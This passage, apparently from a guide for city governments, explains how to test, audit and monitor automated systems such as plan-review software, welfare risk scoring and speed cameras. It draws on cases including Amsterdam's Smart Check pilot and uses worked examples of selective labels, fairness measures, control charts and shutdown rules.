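In practice, errors are not independent. A poor scan can cause errors in a dozen checks on one plan, while the software may make none on a clear drawing. In the most extreme case, the software would get either all 40 checks on a plan right or all of them wrong, and 98% accuracy would leave 98% of plans without an error. The true share lies between that and the 45% expected if errors were independent, and a city can find it by counting the test plans with no errors. The average is 0.8 errors per plan in either case.

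### Wrong fails and wrong passes

When the software wrongly fails a plan, it mainly wastes the applicant's time. If the software is optional, an experienced architect can ignore the result and apply anyway. In Honolulu, applicants now can't submit an application until it meets all of CivCheck's requirements. They can add comments for the city's examiners, but the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting does not explain whether a comment is enough to get past a wrong fail. Some applicants may change a legal design just to satisfy the software.

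A wrong pass does harm if the examiner relies on it. In Seattle, the examiners reviewed the plans themselves, so they found the roughly 81 defects that the software had passed. If they had skipped half of the items marked as passed, about 40 of those defects could have reached construction. The checks included smoke alarms, bedroom escape windows, and the fire separation between buildings.

A site inspector may still notice the defect, but fixing it then costs much more. Chen roughly estimates that correcting a drawing costs at most $500, while correcting the same defect once the walls are closed costs $5,000 to $25,000.

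In a focus group, Seattle's staff warned that examiners might concentrate on the items the software lists and that applicants might assume the list replaces the building code. Chen expects examiners to concentrate on the failed items and trust the passes, but she acknowledges that nobody has studied automation bias in plan review specifically.

A city can reduce wrong passes by having the software return "unclear" whenever it cannot find a dimension or reads one with low confidence. Examiners would then have more items to check by hand, which is probably worth the time for escape windows but may not be for the width of a garage entrance.

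### Testing on plans with known defects

To test the software, a city can start with a few hundred past applications and the corrections its examiners required. It needs the drawings as first submitted, because later versions no longer contain the defects. These originals can be hard to find. When Arizona State University's *Building Permit Review* project examined permit files from Scottsdale, the first versions were missing and the drawings contained the examiners' red marks. Software tested on such drawings might read the marks instead of finding the defects itself. A city with the same problem should begin saving clean copies of new applications before it buys any software.

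The old corrections are also incomplete, because examiners miss defects. A second examiner should review each test plan without seeing the first examiner's corrections. If the software then reports a defect that neither examiner listed, someone should check the drawing again before counting the report as a false alarm. The city should not share the test plans with the supplier, which could otherwise tune its software to them.

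A city can score the software separately on each rule, since an average can hide a rule that the software nearly always gets wrong. But some defects are so rare that past plans contain few examples. In a sample of Seattle's applications, 9 of 12 broke the limit on how much of the plot a building may cover, while only 1 of 18 had a problem with hallway width. At that rate, the city would need about 540 applications to find 30 with a hallway problem. It would be quicker to take 30 plans that comply and have a drafter make the hallways too narrow. Some of these altered plans should be scans or hand drawings, since clean digital files are easier to read.

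In the next step, a **shadow run**, the software checks every new application for a few months, but neither examiners nor applicants see the results. Staff compare the results with the examiners' corrections only after the corrections have gone out, so the results can't influence the examiners, as they could have in Seattle. The run also includes the incomplete and badly drawn applications that staff may have left out of the test set. The city should record how long the examiners take, so that it can later tell whether the software saves time or whether people are checking less.

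**Blind review of passed plans.** Once the software is in regular use, the city can no longer treat its examiners' decisions as independent. It should regularly draw a random sample of plans that passed, mix in some that failed, and give them to an examiner who has not seen the earlier results. If the sample must be small, the review should focus on rules whose violation could injure someone. Site inspectors can also report any defect that was visible on the approved plan.

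**The city should test the software again after every change.** Seattle's checks refer to the 2025 edition of its zoning code and the 2021 edition of its residential code, and each new edition can change the rules. A new AI model can also change how the software reads drawings. Before switching, the city should run the old and new versions on the same test plans. The following results are hypothetical.

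| Rule | Plans that break it | Found by old version | Found by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side setback | 60 | 54 (90%) | 59 (98%) |
| Smoke alarms | 60 | 50 (83%) | 57 (95%) |
| Bedroom escape windows | 30 | 28 (93%) | 19 (63%) |
| All three | 150 | 132 (88%) | 135 (90%) |

The new version finds more defects overall but misses 11 escape windows instead of 2. A city that looked only at the total would install it. With scores for each rule, the city could see the problem and either keep the old version until the supplier fixes it, or use the new one and have examiners check every escape window by hand.

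## How can a city check a system that chooses whom to inspect or help?

A city can check such a system only if it also examines some of the cases the system did not choose. Suppose software screens 1,000 benefit applications and flags 100, and investigators find that 40 of the 100 are faulty. The city can't tell from those results alone whether the software found nearly all the faulty applications or only a tenth of them.

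The city then draws 100 of the other 900 applications at random, and investigators find that 10 are faulty, so about 90 of the 900 are probably faulty. The system therefore found 40 of roughly 130 faulty applications, or about 31%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 | about 90 | about 130 |
| In order | 60 | about 810 | about 870 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 48%, but the check is still informative. Investigators who picked 100 applications at random would have found about 13 faults, so the system does about three times as well as chance. Overall accuracy would not have been a useful measure for the city, because the system classifies about 85% of the 1,000 applications correctly, while one that never flagged anyone would get about 87% right.

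### Why the hit rate says so little

A risk score usually comes from a model that has learned which features were associated with faults in past cases. Staff start with the highest scores and continue until they run out of time or reach a fixed cut-off.

A city can easily calculate a system's *hit rate*, the share of examined cases that turn out to be faulty. But it learns whether a case was faulty only if it examines that case (the selective labels problem), and very different systems can have the same hit rate, such as 40%.

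| Faulty share of the 900 unflagged applications | Faults missed | Share of all faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 2% | 18 | 69% |
| 10% | 90 | 31% |
| 40% | 360 | 10% |

In the last row, the system is no better than drawing names from a hat.

The unexamined group can also include serious cases. In a simulated example in *Hidden Tails* (2026), the average loss among the worst cases was 0.64 when calculated from only the observed outcomes and 0.78 when calculated from all outcomes.

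*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a sampling plan for AI-labelled research data, but a city could use it too. A person reads every record that the AI flags or finds ambiguous, every record where another data field contradicts the AI, and a random sample of the rest. In one test, a pilot of 400 records found only four misses, too few to support a conclusion.

Random checks burden people who gave no cause for suspicion. Amsterdam's welfare investigators can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. A city could limit the random check to rereading the file, but this might miss faults that a full investigation would find. To compare randomly chosen applicants fairly with flagged ones, the city would then have to count only the faults that the files reveal in both groups.

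Systems that choose whom to help are also hard to check because the help changes the outcome. Suppose a score predicts which households will lose their homes, and the city helps the 100 with the highest scores. If only ten lose their homes, the score may have been wrong about the other 90, or the help may have worked. To find out, the city needs to know what happened to similar households that got no help. If it can't help everyone anyway, it can hold a lottery among households with nearly equal scores and compare those that got help with those that didn't.

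### How a list can confirm itself

Cities often retrain a system on its own results, which can create a *feedback loop*. Suppose 10% of restaurants in each of two districts break the hygiene rules. Out of habit, inspectors make 600 visits to the north and 400 to the south, and find 60 and 40 offenders. Software that counts offenders will rank the north as worse and send most inspectors there again. If it eventually sends all of them, the city will find 100 offenders in the north and none in the south, which will seem to confirm the ranking.

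Counting offenders per visit avoids this mistake, but only while inspectors visit the south. If they stop and the share of offenders there later doubles to 20%, nobody will notice.

The same can happen with individual applications. If the model never flags a type of fault, investigators never record it, so the retrained model has no examples of it to learn from. The model gets even worse if the city labels all unexamined applications as correct, because the faults it missed then enter the training data as correct applications.

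A city can break the loop by reserving a fixed share of its visits for random checks. If it reserves 100 of its 1,000 visits and divides them equally between the districts, inspectors make at least 50 visits a year to the south. After two years, they will have found offenders in about 20% of 100 visits there, compared with 10% in the north, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Checking some cases at random only slightly reduces the number of faults found. In the benefits example, investigators who use 10 of their 100 checks for random unflagged applications will find about 37 faults instead of 40. The city has to record which cases it drew at random and weight them correctly when it retrains the system, because each of those ten represents 90 applications.

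In El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues' *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, a Dutch advisory commission of academics, ombudsmen and a city alderman advises cities to combine several methods when selecting welfare recipients for re-examination, including profiles written by experts and random selection. The combination is meant to prevent tunnel vision and false feedback.

### When every outcome is known

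Selective labels were not a problem in Chicago's 2014 test of restaurant inspections. For two months, inspectors visited about 1,600 food businesses in their usual order, and the city's data team compared that order with a ranking by risk score. According to the city's own evaluation, inspectors found 55% of the critical violations in the first half of their visits. They would have found 69% if they had followed the ranking, and about 50% if they had visited in a random order. With the ranking, they would also have found violations about a week earlier on average.

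The city could calculate this because inspectors visited every business on the list, including those with low scores. The test therefore shows that the score helped to decide whom to visit first, but not that a city could safely skip the lowest-scoring businesses.

Even complete results depend on who inspects. Chicago's model used the inspector assigned to a business as one of its predictors, because some inspectors recorded critical violations much more often than others. A business could therefore score high because its kitchen was dirty or because its inspector was strict.

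### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) was a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested it more thoroughly than most and then abandoned it. Much of what is known about it comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, which the Pulitzer Center published as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

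Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to the investigations department. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. When the city began designing the model in 2019, it wanted to investigate fewer people and find faults in a larger share of the applications it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

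The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which calculates a score largely by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised it. It used 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets, income, housing situation and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged applications with a score above 0.56.

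The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes three human steps after the model flagged an application. One enforcement employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third person, in the income department, made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which did not represent ordinary applicants well. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The data also covered only people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whom the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group,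 the model could learn to flag people from that group more often.

Rotterdam had taken far fewer precautions with its earlier welfare model. The model ranked recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with a migration background, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city said it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. It stopped using the model, and the advice commission later judged that such a complex method could not meet its requirement for an explainable selection.

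### Correcting the first bias

Amsterdam first ran its model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. For each group, the city calculated the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by all applicants in the group. It chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

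The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch nationality than Dutch applicants, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag those with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which few public bodies do before introducing a model, and found the opposite pattern.

| | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
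|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | City made no correction for sex |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

To correct the bias, the developers *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among the other applications, they did the reverse. The retrained model associated the features of non-Western applicants less strongly with faults, and the difference in false positive share almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

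Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal averages could hide unequal treatment of smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Lighthouse Reports later found that the first model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that the corrective reweighting increased the difference. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children.

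### The live pilot

In 2023, the corrected model screened nearly 1,600 new applications, and its flags now had real consequences. The register gives the dates as April to July, but Lighthouse Reports gives them as June to August.

The accounts also differ on how the city compared the model with people. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both could be true if the human review was the enforcement employee's check described in the register. That employee checked the model's label and did not select applications independently, so any comparison with caseworkers would have to use the caseworkers' earlier results.

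The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but it increased them. Its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The extra investigations probably happened because the model had learned from data in which over half the cases deserved investigation, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

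Part of that reversal may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from slightly below zero to about seven percentage points, so the pilot was probably too small to show whether the model treated women worse. With another year of applications at the same rate, the city could have measured the difference to within about two points.

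### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model. But he acknowledged that the city could not say for certain that it was not discriminating, and a longer test would have meant more needless investigations of real people. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

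Other city sources are more positive. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the pilot gave positive results on the chosen measures, and the project ended because of the city council's concerns. This account is hard to reconcile with what the alderman said or with the results Lighthouse Reports obtained. In its register entry, the city now lists Smart Check as out of use but still claims that it selects applications better than staff and leads to fewer needless investigations. The entry does not explain why the city stopped the project.

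Algorithm registers may generally be a poor place to find such problems. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with eight municipal staff, ombudsmen and campaigners to study a rule-based welfare tool from another Dutch city's register. The participants identified hazards they would not have found from the register alone, such as worsening performance and wrong decisions that people could not contest.

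Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers, whose selection was also biased. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. In the pilot, the model was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers, so its bias alone does not show that it was worse than they were. The stronger reason to stop was that the model led to more investigations and was not clearly better at choosing whom to investigate.

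### Why fairness measures disagree

A city has to compare error rates between groups, as it does between districts, and the result depends on which error rate it uses. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for Amsterdam's first model. The last row of the table follows from the other four rows.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
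| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Missed, out of those who deserved investigation | 56% | 41% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the non-Dutch were far more likely to be flagged than the Dutch. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so anyone who looked only at that share, the false discovery rate, would have concluded that the model was biased against the Dutch. These figures imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation. Both shares are far above normal, so the table can be used to compare the groups but not to estimate how often an ordinary applicant would be flagged.

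The measures can conflict even if a model treats every group the same. In this hypothetical example, the model catches 60% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty applications | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty applications flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Sound applications flagged | 90 | 80 |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 40% |

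The false discovery rates differ because group A has fewer faults to find. The city could bring both rates to 50% without changing the 90 and 80 wrong flags, but the model would then have to catch 90% of the faults in group A and only 40% in group B. These three measures cannot all be equal across the groups unless the groups have the same fault rate or the model never flags a sound application.

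In Amsterdam, the reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates but widened the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. That is too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

The calculation also depends on the fault rates being correct. If past caseworkers wrongly labelled foreign applicants as suspicious, part of the difference between 47% and 60% comes from those mistakes. Random checks by people who aren't told an applicant's nationality would give a better estimate, though names and documents may still reveal it.

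Outsiders rarely get to make such comparisons. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are still comparatively few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use. Amsterdam could not legally share its applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports sent code to city officials, who ran it and returned only totals. Other cities could copy this, but the outsiders have to trust the totals. When Amsterdam repeated some of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

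### What welfare recipients objected to

Amsterdam also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others. City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021. After members objected to certain variables, the developers used fewer and dropped age. In March 2022, the council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it.

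The council argued that screening everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. At that rate, the 1,600 applications in the pilot would have included about 48 fraudulent ones. A system that wrongly flagged only 5% of the other applications would have put about 78 people under suspicion. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so it had more than 48 cases to find, but an applicant who has made a mistake may need help with the form more than an investigation.

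De Koning thought the council would never have supported the project, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. One member, Anke van der Vliet, said that everyone had distrusted the project from the start. She agreed that the existing process discriminated too, and said the council had always pointed this out. In its *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city cites the council's "valuable input" on Smart Check as an example of participation. The city used that input to change the model, but went ahead with the pilot against the council's advice.

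Better error rates would not have settled this disagreement. Even if a model found every faulty application, flagged nobody wrongly and treated all groups alike, people could object to a city looking for mistakes in its poorest residents' applications. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply for it. Bodaar has since said the city will no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

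Amsterdam uses an algorithm to help decide who gets relief from municipal taxes. Since July 2025, it has selected the requests that qualify, and an employee makes the final decision, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. A mistake can lead a poor household to pay a tax it does not owe. To find such mistakes, the city would need to check a random sample of the requests that the tool did not select, but this would still miss people who never asked for relief.

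### When there is too little help for everyone

A system that ranks people for help can produce large differences between groups even if it scores everyone correctly. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of distributing scarce places. Strict ranking gives the first category everything it needs before the next gets anything, while weighting gives each category a fixed share.

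One model allocates housing among homeless families and single adults, using the shelter population of a large North American city in October 2024. If there were housing for only 5% of these people and families had strict priority, 5.5% of refugees would get a place, compared with 4.4% of other people. The model has no rule about refugees, but a larger proportion of refugees are in families.

A gap of about one percentage point, which an official may consider small, means that refugees waiting for a home have a 26% better chance of getting one. When the researchers instead reserved 70% of the places for families and 30% for single adults, the relative difference fell to 13%. The relative difference also shrinks as the number of places grows, because under strict ranking everyone eventually gets one.

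Weighting would move about 140 of the 468 places in the example from families to single adults. If the families are in greater danger, the more equal distribution could do more harm, and these percentages would not show it. Moon and Guha chose the weights arbitrarily and did not measure need, so their example can't show which method is better.

A city could choose whom to help by lottery, which gives everyone the same chance but may be unacceptable when some people need help far more urgently than others. It could limit the lottery to people with similar needs, then compare those who were chosen with those who weren't to find out whether the help works.

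## How does a city notice that a system has got worse, and when should it switch it off?

In January 2026, a construction company in Philadelphia knocked down a sign warning drivers of a speed camera on North Broad Street. Somebody reported the missing sign within weeks, but the parking authority left the camera on and kept issuing fines until 22 April. It later cancelled 23,195 violations and refunded about $1.25 million to drivers who had already paid, according to PhillyVoice's *PPA explains why it refunded more than $1.25 million* (2026).

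### Why a system that passed its test fails later

A test measures how accurate a system is with the streets, rules and software of one period. *Drift* is a change in any of these that makes the system less accurate than it was in the test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US standards agency NIST, adds that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which can't reproduce everything that happens in real use. The report is mainly about generative AI, but Rao, Keller and colleagues consider its ideas relevant to other systems too.

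Some faults begin on a particular day, such as when a new bus route opens but the system's map still shows the old stops, or when the council changes the loading hours. A supplier can also cause a sudden fault. On 21 July 2026, a software update by Verra Mobility changed the internal location codes of the speed cameras in Colorado Springs. Drivers at 34 of the 1,212 locations stored in the system were fined $80 instead of $40. Police staff noticed on 1 September, after 2,764 wrong fines, according to KOAA's *Colorado Springs police issue refunds after speed camera software error doubles fines*. The drivers had been speeding, so an audit that only compared the photographs with the alleged offence would have missed the error.

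Other changes are slow. Dirt builds up on a lens, or a tree grows in front of a sign. More drivers may also start paying for parking, which raises the share of fines that are wrong even if the camera is as accurate as before. If that share climbs from 5% to 7% over a year, no week looks much worse than the one before. A city therefore has to compare each week with a fixed baseline from the original test. If it keeps updating the baseline from recent months, the baseline will rise along with the share of wrong fines.

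### Warning signs, from the fastest to the slowest

| Warning sign | What it can detect | How soon | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Dirty or shifted cameras, missing data, flags outside permitted hours | Minutes to a day | A clear picture proves nothing about the map or the rules |
| Flags per camera or street | Wrong settings or a changed street layout at one site | A day to a week | Roadworks, holidays and better driving also change the number |
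| Repeated flags on one car or person | Wrong records, unregistered permits | Days | Some people do break the rules every day |
| Reviewers' rejections | Errors that show on the screen | Days to weeks | The number also depends on how carefully reviewers look |
| Appeals | Errors that only the person affected knows about | Weeks to months | Most people don't appeal, and some can't |
| Audit samples | Any error the person checking has the information to recognise | Weeks to months | A small sample misses rare faults |

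Input checks take little staff time because software can do them. It can compare today's picture of a street with an older one, count the plates it could barely read, or reject any flag from outside the permitted hours. In Alexandria, Virginia, a school-zone camera that should work only when children arrive and leave also issued tickets at other times. Police dismissed 115 tickets issued over about six months, according to FOX 5 DC's *Alexandria police to refund, dismiss tickets after speed camera error*. Software that checked each ticket's time against a separate copy of the school's schedule would have caught the first wrong ticket.

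The number of flags would hardly have shown this fault, because the 115 tickets amount to less than one a day, while the same camera issued almost 7,000 citations over an earlier six-month period. Flag counts are better at revealing large changes. If a camera normally produces 40 flags a day, chance alone will rarely take the count below 21 or above 59, so a day with 150 flags, or with none, warrants a site visit.

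A city that monitors 100 cameras will get a false alarm about every three days, even if each camera is outside its limits by chance on only 0.3% of days. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends statistical methods that control the share of false alarms when many monitors run at once. A simpler remedy is to act only when a camera is outside its limits two days in a row, and to compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks.

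Repeated flags on one car, the signal behind the Dutch circuit breakers, can reveal a fault in the records that affects other people too.

Reviewers' rejections are the easiest figure to misread, because they fall both when the system improves and when reviewers miss more of its errors. Suppose 10% of 10,000 flags are wrong, and reviewers reject 60% of the wrong flags and none of the correct ones. They reject 600 flags, and 400 wrong fines go out. Some months later, they reject only 300 of 10,000. The system may have improved so that only 5% of its flags are wrong, and 200 wrong fines go out. Or the reviewers may be tired and catch only 30% of the wrong flags, and 700 go out. The rejection rate is 3% either way, so the city needs planted cases or an audit to tell which has happened.

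### Why one upheld appeal should start a search

An appeal gives the city information it lacks. The driver knows, for example, that the sign was missing or that a permit lay behind the windscreen. If the city cancels that one fine without fixing the cause, the same error may lead to more fines, as seems to have happened in some Dutch cities.

Suppose a fault causes 20 wrong fines a day, and one in ten of the drivers objects. On average, the tenth wrong fine will be the first to draw an objection. If the letter, the objection and the decision together take six weeks, the fault will cause another 840 wrong fines before the city upholds that objection.

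The best documented example comes from England's national roads, where some motorways have speed limits that change with the traffic. A delay between the signs and certain cameras meant that drivers could be recorded as speeding just after the limit changed. One driver's dashcam footage contradicted the camera, and the police reported this to National Highways, the agency that runs these roads, on 25 January 2025. An independent review led by Tracy Westall found that the fault might have stayed undetected without that footage, according to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026).

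National Highways later searched other sites and found about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, across 154 cameras. But it took until October to establish that the problem was national. On 17 October, almost nine months after the police alert, National Highways had the supplier stop sending the data to police, according to a minister's statement to Parliament, Lightwood's *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* (2025). The Westall review found ten missed opportunities to respond sooner. Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* attributes them to a lack of accessible data and clear leadership.

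A random audit sample would have been a poor way to find this fault. The affected cameras had about six million activations, and only about one in 2,260 was wrong. A sample of 200 a week would have included a wrong one every 11 weeks on average, and the checker would have needed the sign's log to recognise it.

After upholding an appeal, a city should write down the cause and ask which other cases could share it. If a driver wins because a branch covered a sign, the city should check every fine from that camera since the last photograph that shows the sign clearly. Starting from the date of the complaint would leave out everyone fined earlier. If the cause is a setting or a software version, the city has to check fines from every camera that uses it.

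A low number of successful appeals can also mean that the appeals process has broken down. In Miami-Dade County, Florida, school bus cameras recorded drivers who passed while the bus's stop arm was out. Some drivers received $225 fines although they were on the far side of a raised median, where passing is legal. According to the Miami Herald's *Miami-Dade Public Schools relaunching controversial bus camera program*, drivers who contested the fines waited for court dates that never came, and many simply paid. Reporters exposed the errors, which the appeals system had failed to do. A city should also track how many appeals are awaiting a decision, and for how long.

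### A control chart for weekly audits

A weekly audit produces a different error rate each time, even if nothing has changed. A *control chart* shows how much of this variation chance can explain. The city plots each week's rate and draws limits three standard deviations from the baseline:

limits = *p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the baseline error rate and *n* is the number of cases checked each week. Suppose 5% of fines were wrong in the original test, and staff now check 200 randomly chosen fines a week. The standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.54 percentage points. The upper limit is three standard deviations above the baseline, or about 9.6%. A week with 19 errors (9.5%) is within the limit, and a week with 20 (10%) sets off the alarm.

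If the true rate stays at 5%, the chart signals by chance in about 0.27% of weeks, or once in seven years. If the rate doubles to 10%, the chart has a 53% chance of signalling in any one week, a 78% chance of signalling at least once within two weeks, and a 95% chance within four.

The lower limit is about 0.4%, so a week with no errors also triggers an alarm. The system may have improved, but the person checking is at least as likely to have stopped looking closely.

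Checking more fines narrows the chart's limits. If the city checks 800 fines a week, the upper limit falls to 7.3%, and the chart would detect a doubling of the error rate in the first week about 99% of the time. At three minutes per fine, the checks take 40 hours a week instead of ten.

The chart is much worse at finding small changes. Suppose one camera produces 2% of a city's fines, and a wrong setting makes all of its fines wrong. The citywide error rate rises from 5% to about 7%. The chart has only a 7% chance of signalling each week, so it takes 14 weeks on average to signal. Flag counts for that camera would probably reveal the fault much sooner.

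### How a cumulative sum finds smaller changes

A control chart tests each week separately. If 10 errors a week is normal, four weeks with 15, 16, 14 and 17 errors would all pass, even though so many high weeks in a row are unlikely to be chance. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up these small excesses. The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes it as effective for catching subtle, gradual changes. Hospitals face much the same problem with AI that reads scans.

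The city first chooses a weekly allowance, about halfway between the normal number of errors and the number it wants to detect. With 200 fines a week, that is 12, halfway between 10 errors (5%) and 14 (7%). Each week, staff subtract the allowance from the number of errors and add the result to a running total:

new total = old total + errors this week − 12

If the result is negative, they set the total to zero so that earlier good weeks can't hide a new problem. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 12, which happens to equal the allowance.

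| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 200 fines | 13 | 16 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 17 |
| Running total | 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 14 |

The alarm comes in week 6, although no week comes close to the 20 errors that would trigger the control chart. The next table compares how long the two methods take, on average, to raise an alarm.

| True error rate | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
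|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change, so any alarm is false) | about 375 weeks | about 430 weeks |
| 6% | about 56 weeks | about 22 weeks |
| 7% | about 14 weeks | about 6 weeks |
| 10% | about 2 weeks | about 2 weeks |

When the rate rises to 7%, the cumulative sum detects the change more than twice as fast as the other method, without causing more false alarms. When the rate doubles, the two are about equally fast. Both use the same audit results, so a city can run them side by side without extra checking, though this will cause slightly more false alarms.

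Neither method shows what went wrong. A rise to 7% could come from the software, a new rule, better driver compliance, or a new, stricter auditor. Staff can start by sorting the wrong fines by camera, offence and date. They can also give the new auditor some cases that a colleague has already decided.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

An alarm is of little use if nobody knows what to do next. Rao and colleagues write that participants in the workshops behind the NIST report said it was often unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found something unusual. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) recommends that an organisation set alert thresholds when it first defines what the system is for and, before the system goes into use, name the people who must respond to alerts.

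Fixing the thresholds early also protects the city from its own motives. A camera brings in money, and once an alarm has gone off, managers can always think of a reason to wait another week. A city might adopt rules like these:

| What happens | What the city does |
|---|---|
| A sign is missing or a camera has the wrong settings | Switches off that camera the same day |
| One camera's flags are outside their limits two days running | Holds its fines until someone has visited the site |
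| An appeal succeeds for a reason that others may share | Holds similar fines and searches for earlier ones within a week |
| The cumulative sum reaches 12 | Looks for the cause within two weeks |
| An audit finds 20 or more errors in 200 fines | Holds all fines until it knows the cause |
| The cause is still unknown after two weeks | Switches off the whole system |

The exact numbers depend on how many wrong fines the city will accept, which is a political choice. Three of these rules begin by holding fines, because a held fine can still be sent later if the legal deadline allows. A false alarm then delays fines by a few days. The Philadelphia authority gained nothing by leaving the camera on, because it had to cancel every violation from those months and pay for the letters and refunds.

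Someone must also be able to carry out the rule for switching a system off. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the authority and skill to intervene and being able to do so in practice at that moment. An analyst who sees the alarm lacks the authority if the department that depends on revenue from the cameras has to sign off first. A manager may have the authority but have to ask the supplier to stop the cameras, which may take days.

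A city can often switch off part of a system. When police in Jackson, Georgia, found that speed cameras near a school had the wrong speed limit, they suspended enforcement there, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia police report misfunctioning speed cameras near elementary school* (2026). A city can also stop enforcing a single type of offence. A partial shutdown keeps the rest of the system running, but it is safe only if the city knows what caused the fault and can tell which cases it affects.

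### How Miami-Dade stopped its bus cameras

Miami-Dade's school bus camera programme went through nearly every stage of a shutdown. The school district started it in May 2024 with a private company, BusPatrol, and sheriff's deputies reviewed the violations. In March 2025, after the newspaper investigation, the sheriff suspended enforcement for median violations only, according to WIOD's *Miami-Dade Sheriff Halts Enforcement Of School Bus Camera Violations* (2025).

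Stopping citations for one type of offence was not enough, because the paperwork also had errors that could affect drivers who really had passed a bus illegally. Many citations carried a wrong number, so court staff couldn't find them when drivers came to appeal. They also showed a fine of $225 instead of $344. Drivers who paid the lower amount still owed $119 in the court's records, and the state received notices to suspend their licences. On 17 April, the sheriff withdrew her deputies from the programme altogether, according to Government Technology's *Miami Sheriff Pulls School Bus Cameras Over 'Significant Errors'* (2025).

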